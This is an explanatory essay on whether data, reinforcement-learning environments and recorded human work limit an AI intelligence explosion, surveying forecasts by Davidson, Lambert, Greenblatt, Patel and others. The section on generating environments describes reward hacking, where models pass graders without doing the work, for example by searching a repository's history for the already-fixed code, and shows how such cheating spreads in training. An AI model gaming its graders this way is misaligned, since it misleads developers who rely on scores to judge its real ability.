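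*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes an exception for coding because a code file is the work itself, while most writing about other jobs only describes the work, and because AI companies can learn from their own use of coding tools. Reed still doubts that an isolated AI system could tell whether it was really improving. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on one coding benchmark. An AI that trained its successors to satisfy such graders might mistake higher scores for better research.

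Asked about the data shortage in general, Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." For AI research in particular, he argues that AI companies can observe the work more closely than any other job. They can see where their systems fail, write tests and demonstrations for those tasks, and ask their own staff for help until well into the intelligence explosion. He adds that AI can match people overall before it matches them at every skill, because it can compensate with speed, numbers and constant checking.

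If unrecorded skills were a fixed stock, collecting them would delay the explosion once and leave γ unchanged. But the skills may change as the field does. A reader of Davidson's Forethought article suggested that maintaining good research taste as the field advances requires learning from few examples. On this view, an accelerating explosion might be impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do. Reed's objection would then apply again with every new technique.

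Testing whether a method works at full scale can also take a weeks-long experiment, however many AI researchers are waiting for the result. This adds a fixed amount of time to every step rather than a fixed percentage, so the delay would eventually take up most of the loop, like the three-month data-making step in the earlier example.

Past spending on data gives some idea of how much human work AI would have to replace. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expects laboratories to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time AI research is automated, and cites this as a main reason to doubt a software-only explosion. The objection is serious if each new generation of AI needs a comparable human effort, but much less serious if that effort produces systems that can build the next environments themselves.

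### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to their own development but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three things a self-improvement loop must do: keep producing better models, produce larger improvements each time, and run without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, and he expects progress over the next few years to look more linear than exponential.

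Part of the friction comes from what AI can optimise. Agents can already lower a model's prediction error, but Lambert points out that this doesn't guarantee people will find the model more useful. Good researchers make many ideas work together, while an automated system usually optimises one score at a time. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, he wrote that each additional task was becoming more expensive to solve.

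These observations suggest rising difficulty, but that alone doesn't refute an explosion, because β already accounts for it. The same applies to the "complexity brake", an idea Lambert takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The conclusion would change only if difficulty rose faster than it did in the period from which forecasters estimated β.

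Lambert's argument about parallel work is a more direct challenge. Ten thousand copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and some work can't be divided. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, adding workers can't make it go more than ten times as fast. In the growth equation, more duplication means a lower λ. If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, which fits Davidson's estimate of five doublings, λ has to fall by only a sixth to end acceleration. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell adds that the outcome depends on how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work.

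Lambert also doubts that AI will discover new paradigms, and Reed agrees. If they are right, the paradigm tax hardly matters, because AI would seldom invent anything that humans hadn't already written much about. The explosion would be limited to the improvements that remain within current methods.

Readers of the essay on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, questioned how long the friction would last. One asked whether developers could eventually turn much of AI research into tasks that are easy to check, which large numbers of agents could work on with little friction. Another asked whether the limit on parallel work was permanent or just the current bottleneck. A third expected AI to produce a nearly endless supply of useful mathematical data. Someone replied in the same discussion that models are "quite awful" at making data, though good at getting the most out of existing data.

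So far, progress has been less linear than Lambert predicted. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that friction hasn't yet cancelled the benefit of automation, although people were still doing part of the research.

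## Reinforcement-learning environments and verifiers as the scarce input

In AI research, people still build the tasks on which models practise. After pretraining, much of a model's improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. More compute allows more attempts, but it doesn't by itself supply new tasks or reliable scores. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that, as he understood it, companies had too few useful environments to scale reinforcement learning further, which he called "a type of data constraint".

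### From a task to a weight update

Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for a 2026 FAQ published by Epoch AI. They define an environment as the set of actions a model can take and the setting that determines what those actions do, such as a file system or a copy of a website. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which may be a program or another model using a rubric.

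A software repository with a bug is a typical example:

1. An engineer saves the repository at a version that contains the bug, along with the operating system and tools needed to run it.
2. The model gets a description of the bug. It can read files, edit them and run commands, but it can't see the tests that will score its work.
3. It makes 16 separate attempts, each of them thousands of tokens long.
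4. The grader runs the hidden tests on each attempt. Some tests failed before and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 if not.
5. The training procedure subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

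If all 16 attempts at a task succeed or all 16 fail, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. At a pass rate of 1%, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance, so extra compute can make harder tasks usable. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

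Compute can turn one task into many training examples, because the attempts differ and the model changes between rounds. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used about 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 for testing. With 16 attempts at each of the others, one pass produced about 830,000 examples, and they then went through the same problems again. The model eventually performed better if they permanently dropped any problem it already solved at least 90% of the time. As a model improves, it starts to solve some problems that it always failed, and others become too easy. Eventually few useful problems remain, and the developer needs new ones.

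Each reinforcement-learning example also carries little information. Ord explains in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that in pretraining, a model gets a token's worth of information for every token. In reinforcement learning, it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens to get a single score, and a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit.

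### Prices, spending and suppliers

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. An environment that replicates a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as deals that let the supplier sell the same work to other labs. Counts of environments mean little on their own, because one replica of Excel might support hundreds of tasks while a coding environment often has just one.

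In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion, so a leading laboratory could afford to spend several billion dollars on tasks if it could find enough good ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle. One founder said that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work was.

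Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, thinks the experts themselves are scarce. He gave Transformer the example of tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing these tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire. He warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop". The two accounts are compatible if experts are plentiful in ordinary software engineering but rare in specialities such as attacking AI systems.

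Specialised startups build many of the environments, as do companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Laboratories also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret, and some software companies probably help build environments around their own products. The market was still growing in mid-2026. In July, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported one acquisition. The same week, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported that insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had invested in another builder. Chinese laboratories buy from American suppliers too. In November, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data firms. That figure includes other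 data services, and there is no separate figure for environments.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that laboratories should pay more per task. They run Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

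64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If a laboratory uses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on compute, so saving money on a $100 task makes little sense if its poor quality wastes that compute. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, more than most prices in Barber and Denain's FAQ. They may have overestimated the cost of compute, since $15 was a retail price.

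Their figure also shows why the shortage is of good tasks, not tasks in general. A billion dollars would buy 5 million tasks at $200 each, but training on all of them would take $12 billion of compute, so a developer would run short of compute before it ran short of tasks.

### Rebuilding existing software

Models could need a very large amount of practice. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, measured it by how long the tasks would take people. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Raising reinforcement-learning compute a thousandfold, to about the level of a leading pretraining run, would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the number of attempts per task stayed the same. Barnett and colleagues considered 10,000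 years the right order of magnitude, roughly the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. If each task takes a person eight hours, a developer would need 11 million tasks, which would cost $11 billion at $1,000 each.

The Mechanize founders proposed getting these tasks from existing software, through what they call replication training. A model must rebuild a program from a detailed specification, and the grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original, so people don't have to judge each attempt. The tasks can also be long, and they reward a model for noticing and fixing its own mistakes.

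The founders acknowledge that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that this training would teach high-level management or planning outside software. The training can't directly reward a model for writing a better program than the original, which would matter once AI research has moved beyond human-made examples.

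### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance improves when compute grows but the model and its training problems stay the same. Their equation is:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, and R₀ is that share at the start. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, about the value in one of their fits, the model has made 90% of its possible gain when C is three times M and 99% when C is ten times M, so compute beyond that can add only the last 1%.

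The equation predicted the later results of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its first half. But the ceiling depends on the method and the model. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and a much larger model beat an 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues leave the effect of the amount of training data to future work. Their experiments show that practising on a fixed set of problems has diminishing returns, but they don't show how far new problems would raise the ceiling.

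In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord examined the performance curves OpenAI had published for its reasoning models by October 2025. Raising a score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Letting the model think for 100 times as long when answering had the same effect. Developers could afford such increases in training because they had started with very little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could be scaled cheaply for only about one more tenfold increase, and that further gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking.

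The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came over the following year, but Ord could still be right about the returns to compute. Gains can also come from better tasks or a better pretrained model, and OpenAI's curves don't separate these effects from the effect of compute.

### New environments, new tasks and repeated attempts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the inputs separately. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to use tools, and varied the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task while holding the other two fixed. They defined loss as minus the logarithm of the success rate. The part of the loss that each input could remove fell as a power of that input. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding:

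| Input | Exponent | Reduction from doubling the input | Increase needed to halve that part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | About 5-fold |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | About 14-fold |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% | About 550-fold |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject. When there were few environments, adding tasks did almost nothing. At the largest compute budget tested, putting nearly all of it into repeated attempts gave a success rate of 42.9%, while dividing it according to the fitted equation gave 51.3%.

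Variety in training environments matters most when it comes from different repositories, apps or websites, rather than from different tools for working with the same one. He and colleagues trained a model on 64 software environments and tested it on repositories it had never seen. It solved 18.0% of the tasks when all 64 environments were based on one repository, and 26.1% when they were based on eight. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) offers similar evidence from robotics. A simulated humanoid performed better on average when it practised more tasks within the same total number of steps.

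He and his colleagues defend the ranking of the exponents but not their exact values. Their largest runs used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, thousands of times less than a leading model uses for reinforcement learning.

Some environments produce new situations almost without limit. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on two games that generate their own levels. They rated the agents with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, which on the usual Elo scale means that the agent trained with more compute would get the higher score in about four comparisons out of five. The trend held well enough to predict runs with up to 100 times the compute. But in one game the best model size didn't always grow with compute, and Zheng and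 colleagues argue that some environments may have no scaling law. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an exponent measured on coding also applies to a task like managing a project.

### Generating environments automatically

If AI can build environments, developers can use compute to produce training tasks as well as attempts at them. Getting an unfamiliar software project to run is a time-consuming part of this work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives this job to agents in two stages. First, an agent reads the project's code and documentation to find the commands that install and test it. Then an agent has to get those commands working, which can include building a stand-in for a missing login system. *Repo2RLEnv* is an experimental tool meant to turn any repository into training tasks with checkable answers.

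He and colleagues also compared the value of generated and real material. In an equal mix of real and generated environments, each environment from the best generator was worth 0.71 of a real one and cost about $4. The figure was 0.54 for tasks from a typical generator and 0.34 for generated attempts. Performance fell 5% below the level reached with real material alone when there were about nine generated environments, three generated tasks or 1.4 generated attempts for every real one. They suggest that generated environments work best because they are programs, which a computer checks every time they run. Generated attempts have no such check and can amplify the model's own mistakes.

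A $4 environment is also much simpler than a $300,000 replica of Slack. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many website replicas are made hastily with AI and are too buggy to be useful.

Scoring errors can be harder to spot than a broken website. A set of tests may miss a bug or reject a correct solution that the test writer didn't expect. Models also find ways to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might look up the answer or search the repository's history for a later version in which the bug is already fixed. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. One founder said that achieving this resistance takes many rounds of checking.

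Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts and cheats in another 2%, and the grader accepts both. In the simplest version of the training procedure, the two behaviours become more common at the same rate, so when the measured pass rate reaches 100%, half of the attempts are still cheating. From then on, every attempt gets the same score, and further training can't correct the problem. With many tasks the result could be worse, because one way of cheating, such as searching the repository's history, might work on all of them, while each real solution works on only one. More compute would then make cheating more common, so the developer has to find and fix the flaw in the grader.

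### Should better environments have produced faster progress?

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argued against some people's expectation that AI capabilities would jump once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included them. A steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which seems huge to the people working on it, and progress would slow if the next one didn't arrive.

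He considered several replies:

- Companies may have started improving their environments only recently. Greenblatt answered that the effort would come at the expense of other work that was nearly as valuable.
- AI may soon be able to build its own environments. He expected AI to help people build mediocre ones first, so the effect would grow gradually. He guessed that fully automating the work would require AI that could complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, perhaps three years away.
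- Companies may be botching their largest training runs. He doubted that fixing this could be worth more than a fourfold gain in effective compute, or about half a year of progress.

Greenblatt still expected environments to matter a great deal. If a company spent 5% of its budget on them, that might be $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. He also expected methods of making environments to improve, though he thought these improvements would be less useful than other software advances for models several years later.

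Overall progress has since been faster than the steady pace he expected, at least at Anthropic. METR thought the automation of AI research was probably the main reason the faster pace lasted, so the faster pace doesn't show that environments were the cause. But the two explanations overlap, because AI now does some of the work of building environments.

Greenblatt's claim that environments were already contributing has better support. Ho credits better data with much of the recent progress, and in his essay for Epoch AI he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments. But nobody has published an estimate of how much of the trend came from environments alone, so Greenblatt's narrower argument remains untested.

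### Adding environments to a forecasting model

A forecaster could treat environments as a stock that people and AI systems add to each year. If some of the work still requires human experts, their time limits how fast the stock can grow:

new environments per year = H / (s × c)

H is the expert hours available each year, c is the hours needed to build one environment, and s is the share of that work that only an expert can do. Suppose a developer has a million expert hours a year and each environment takes 100 hours. If experts do all the work, the developer can build 10,000 environments a year. If AI does 90% of it, the developer can build 100,000, but more AI labour can't raise that number unless s falls further. Each year the forecaster would also subtract environments that have become too easy or out of date.

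The model would then need a rule for reuse, such as He and colleagues' exponent of 0.11 for repeated attempts or Khatri and colleagues' ceiling. It would also need a transfer parameter, t, for how useful an environment built for one kind of task is for another.

To see how much transfer matters, suppose AI research includes 1,000 kinds of task and a model needs 100 environments' worth of practice for each (both figures are invented):

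| Transfer (t) | Environments needed | Time at 10,000 a year | Time at 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.01 | 9,100 | 11 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.1 | 990 | 5 weeks | 4 days |

Raising t from 0 to 0.01 saves about as much time as automating 90% of the building work. In his 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson thought transfer from reinforcement learning was still fairly limited. He wrote that if this continues, automating AI research might require environments for most parts of the research process.

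Researchers have measured some of the parameters such a model would need:

| Parameter | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Returns to more environments, tasks and attempts | Measured by He and colleagues on small models |
| Ceiling for a fixed set of tasks | Measured by Khatri and colleagues, mainly on mathematics |
| Value of generated environments | 0.59 to 0.71 of a real one in an equal mix, by He and colleagues' estimates |
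| Price of a task | $200 to $2,000 in most cases, from Barber and Denain's interviews |
| Share of building work that needs an expert | No measurement; McIntyre's account suggests it is high in some fields |
| Rate at which environments go out of date | No measurement |
| Transfer to other kinds of task | Measured only between similar tasks, such as fixing bugs in different repositories |

To measure transfer properly, researchers would have to train a model on some kinds of research work, test it on others, and find how many environments of the second kind would have produced the same improvement. The test that He and colleagues ran on unseen repositories comes closest, but two repositories have far more in common than do fixing a bug and choosing which experiment to run.

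## Data for automating work outside AI research

In 2023, Davidson defined takeoff as ending only when AI can readily automate every cognitive task. An AI system that does AI research better than anyone but has no data on how insurers settle claims hasn't reached that point. In his simulation, the time between automating AI research and automating insurance depends on compute alone. If insurance work also requires records that no AI company has, automating it will take longer than the simulation predicts.

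Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because they have unmatched data on their own workflows. In a 2026 Forethought article, Davidson treats the spread of AI through the rest of the economy as a separate phase after the software intelligence explosion. He agrees that AI companies will start this phase without data on most jobs, but guesses that AI will learn within a year to do most of the work in competitive industries.

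### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Davidson's guess relies on a distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. A physicist can't practise medicine, though the same human ability to learn produces both physicists and doctors. So an intelligence explosion inside a data centre has to produce an algorithm that can learn jobs from about as much data as a person needs, rather than an AI already trained for any particular job.

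The two AI examples don't show that this kind of efficiency transfers, only that the ability to learn from plentiful data does. AlphaZero started from scratch in each game and played itself millions of times, far more than any person could. The rules of the game also gave it a perfect simulator. The transformer needed a large dataset for each new kind of material. Google's 2020 Vision Transformer did worse than comparable older networks when trained on about a million images, and overtook them only when trained on many more.

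People are a better example. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, though humans did not evolve to drive. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading AI model take up terabytes. So even if evolution did some of the training in advance, it must have passed on mostly a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself, which supports Davidson. However, this is a single case, and evolution tested its learners in the physical world, whereas AI companies would test theirs mostly on computers.

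Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Davidson suggests developing algorithms on coding and mathematics, then checking how fast they learn very different things, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and a few physical tasks. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) similarly proposes measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Such tests measure sample efficiency directly, so success on them would be much stronger evidence than AlphaZero.

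Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved, so there is little evidence of past progress to extrapolate. Larger models wouldn't match human sample efficiency either. Patel calculated from the Chinchilla formula that even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold (about sevenfold with the corrected constants), while people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than models. Davidson has more hope for learning in context, where a model picks up a task from material it reads while working. This is already much more sample-efficient than training, and he expects it to improve enormously during an intelligence explosion.

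### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even an efficient learner needs something to learn from. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 1/3 of a year ≈ 333 years

He rounds this to 300. At 2,000 working hours a year, the unrounded figure comes to about 670,000 hours. Someone with five years in a job has worked about 10,000 hours, so an AI system could need 67 times as much data as that person and still have enough. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people. Paying them $10,000 each would cost $10 billion, which is less than the largest AI companies spend on compute.

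Not all of those hours are usable. A camera misses the reasoning behind a decision, and employers would cut out anything confidential. Routine hours don't weaken the comparison, since the professional sat through them too. But watching is different from practising, because nobody corrects the viewer's mistakes. Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson answers that people also learn from messy data, and that the system learning from the recordings would be far better than today's.

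The recordings would also contain few or no examples of rare events. An emergency that a worker faces once in a 30-year career would appear about 11 times in 333 years of recordings. One that happens once in every 1,000 working years would have only a 28% chance of appearing. Seasonal work may also be missing if it falls outside the four months of recording.

Long projects are the hardest to record in full. Four months of recording 1,000 people who work on one project after another would capture about 3,000 complete projects if each took one month, about 330 if each took three months, and none if each took longer than four months. Recordings of different people could together cover every stage of a two-year project, but none would show both an early decision and how it turned out. Recording more people wouldn't help, though company archives might.

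Some jobs also have fewer than 1,000 people doing them. For skills specific to one role, Davidson expects AI to shadow the person who has the job, as an apprentice would, though he accepts that this would be slower.

### How much data today's methods need

Robotics shows that 670,000 hours might achieve little with current methods. Patel wrote in June that developers had collected millions of hours of demonstrations, yet robots still couldn't perform complex, open-ended tasks. A person, by contrast, can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. Patel also wrote that teaching each office skill, even polishing Word documents, took at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring rubrics and explain their reasoning.

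He thought this inefficiency would matter for jobs that regularly produce unfamiliar problems, but not for common tasks. A company can spread the expense of training for a common task over billions of uses, so it can afford methods that would be far too wasteful for training one person.

Patel's timelines have since become much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Later that month he still said that current systems were worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics couldn't edit his videos. But he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that this will compress years of progress into one year. He is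 therefore betting, like Davidson, that better learning methods will remove most of the need for expert data.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is building data and environments that turn a vague goal into something measurable. Patel replied that recent improvements in pretraining data came mainly from better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Patel's reply fits what Patel and Han found, but their simple tests provide little evidence about what it takes to learn a whole job.

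### The self-driving comparison

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present self-driving cars as a cautionary case study. As Transformer describes it, the cars developed along a path similar to AlphaZero's, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. Prospect reports that the two expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because real use involves many unusual situations.

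In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the difficulty of collecting data. An agent that writes research reports can make some mistakes that would be unacceptable from a shopping agent. He also said that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against his view.

Driving now provides some evidence of the second. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes a driving system that trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human data. It outperformed the previous best system on recorded real-world scenarios. One eight-GPU machine could simulate 42 years of driving per hour, so it could match the 333 years in Davidson's example in about eight hours. Companies that put cars on the road also rely on simulation. Waymo (2026) uses it to discover and test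 rare events before its cars encounter them, and GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* reports that the company simulates tens of thousands of days of human driving every day.

This weakens the claim that driving experience has to come from the road, but it doesn't show that other jobs will be as easy to simulate. Engineers know how cars move and have a lot of footage of other drivers. A hospital ward or a business negotiation is much harder to simulate.

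Some of the delay also comes from proving that a system is safe. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If its fleet drives 100 million miles a year, that takes about three years, however quickly the car learned to drive. The comparison with self-driving is most relevant to jobs where mistakes are dangerous, such as surgery, and much less relevant to jobs such as writing advertisements.

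In July 2026, Narayanan still expected a gradual transition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### When the results don't exist yet

In some fields, the missing information doesn't exist yet. Transformer gives the example that AI might have to wait 60 years to confirm that a medicine slows ageing. This limits what AI can discover more than which jobs it can do. A human researcher has to wait for the same trial, so AI could automate the researcher's job without knowing the result. Slow feedback delays automation only where AI needs more results than people did to become as good at the job.

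Reed argues more broadly that whether a product is good depends on what customers do when offered it, and that no simulation can reveal preferences nobody has yet acted on. Recordings of people at work wouldn't capture reactions to anything new. Narayanan raised a related problem with running a company, where success means doing better than rivals. If every rival uses the same AI, recordings from before they adopted it may no longer show what works.

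Human managers face these difficulties too. They launch products without knowing how customers will react, then adjust. Reed's argument is a strong reason to doubt that AI could become superhuman at business by training only inside a data centre, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could match an ordinary manager after some experience on the job.

### Will firms share their data?

Davidson worries more about organisations refusing to take part than about the time needed to record people. A company's competitive advantage may come from its private data. If an AI company trains on that data and sells the resulting system to everyone, competitors benefit. Business customers currently expect AI suppliers to promise never to train on their data.

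Davidson suggests that an AI company could buy a firm's data for more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps paying in the AI company's shares. The AI company could afford this because a system trained on the data could create far more value across the economy than the firm could alone. Davidson admits that executives might still want to run their own businesses or hold out for a higher price.

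The alternative, which he finds more convincing, is to train a model on one firm's data for that firm's exclusive use. The firm keeps its advantage, but the model learns from less data. If 50 employees do a job, four months of recordings give 17 years of experience instead of 333. That would be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person. If the system needed 100 times the experience of someone with five years in the job, the firm would have to record for 10 years.

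Updating a separate model for each firm is also technically difficult currently. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on one of Patel's podcasts, describes the experience of Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. After hundreds of small updates, models trained on examples start to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

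Davidson lists other reasons a deal might fail, including distrust of the AI company, legal barriers and employees who don't want to train their replacements. He expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, since a firm that refuses would struggle once a rival has automated. That argument is weaker for hospitals, courts and government departments, which don't go out of business when they adopt technology slowly. Reed thinks data owners have far more bargaining power than they realise. He suggests AI companies might avoid negotiating with them by entering industries one at a time and collecting data from their own operations.

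### How the gap depends on data per job

A simple calculation shows how much the amount of data matters. Suppose the explosion lasts a year after AI takes over AI research. Developers then record people at work, and spend three more months training on the results. The table gives the total time from automating AI research to automating a job, depending on how many people they can record:

| Experience needed per job | 100,000 people (a common job) | 1,000 people | 50 people (one firm) |
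|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 300 years | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 7.3 years |
| 3,000 years | 1.3 years | 4.3 years | 61 years |
| 30,000 years | 1.6 years | 31 years | 601 years |

When recording 1,000 people, collecting 300 years of experience instead of 30 adds about three months. Collecting 3,000 years adds nearly three more years, and collecting 30,000 adds another 27. Starting the recordings when the explosion begins would save at most a year.

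Evidence from self-driving cars suggests that current methods belong near the bottom of the table. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even counting the teenager's 16 years of general experience. This is equivalent to at least 16,000 to 160,000 years of experience. If other jobs are similar, and only 1,000 people can be recorded doing a job, an explosion would have to make learning roughly 100 times more efficient for Davidson's one-year guess to hold.

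The length of takeoff also depends on what share of work AI must be able to do before takeoff counts as complete. Suppose half of all cognitive work is in common jobs, 40% is in jobs where developers can record 1,000 people, and 10% is specific to single firms. If AI needs 3,000 years of experience to learn each job, it could do half the work after 1.3 years and 90% after 4.3, but the rest would take 61 years. A model that sets the threshold at 100% would show a very slow takeoff, even though most of the economy would have changed within five years.

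The longest waits in the table are probably overestimates, because AI can learn from its own work as well as from recordings. Once AI can do part of a job, thousands of copies can start working and learn from the results, provided the employer will accept their early mistakes.

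## How much the forecasts move when the data assumption changes

In the running example, halving the reducible loss of the trillion-parameter model takes 49 times the compute if fresh text is free. If the developer's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year (an assumed rate), it will have enough for that run after log 49 ÷ log 4.5, or about 2.6 years. The table repeats the calculation for other sources of data and adds the wait for a second halving. q is the value of a generated token relative to a human one.

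| Source of the extra data | Compute to halve the loss | Wait | Compute to quarter the loss | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free fresh text | 49-fold | 2.6 years | 2,400-fold | 5.2 years |
| Generated text, q = 0.5 | 90-fold | 3.0 years | 4,700-fold | 5.6 years |
| Generated text, q = 0.25 | 170-fold | 3.4 years | 9,300-fold | 6.1 years |
| Generated text, q = 0.1 | 420-fold | 4.0 years | 23,000-fold | 6.7 years |
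| None (the same 15 trillion tokens, used once) | 380,000-fold | 8.5 years | Impossible | Never |

The waits differ much less than the compute needed, because available compute grows exponentially. Each halving of q adds about five and a half months to the wait. A modeller who assumes a q of 0.25 when it is really 0.1 forecasts a date about seven months too early, which is a small error compared with the other uncertainties in these forecasts.

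With no extra data, the first halving takes 8.5 years in theory, but the developer would never reach it in practice, because the model would need 380 quadrillion parameters and compute would have to keep growing at the same rate throughout. The second halving is impossible even in theory, because the data term alone is about half of the original loss. Repeating the text helps by an uncertain amount. The first halving takes 2.7 years under the 2023 equation for repeated data and more than five years under Qin and colleagues' fit.

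Assuming a constant q is also optimistic about generated text. Suppose q is 0.25 but generated text can never add more than the equivalent of five original datasets. The first halving takes about as much compute as before, because a slightly larger model compensates for the cap, but the second halving becomes impossible. The developer's results would look almost the same with or without the cap for the first 3.4 years.

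The example leaves out a lot:

- Compute may grow more slowly. At threefold a year, the waits for free text and for a q of 0.25 become 3.5 and 4.7 years.
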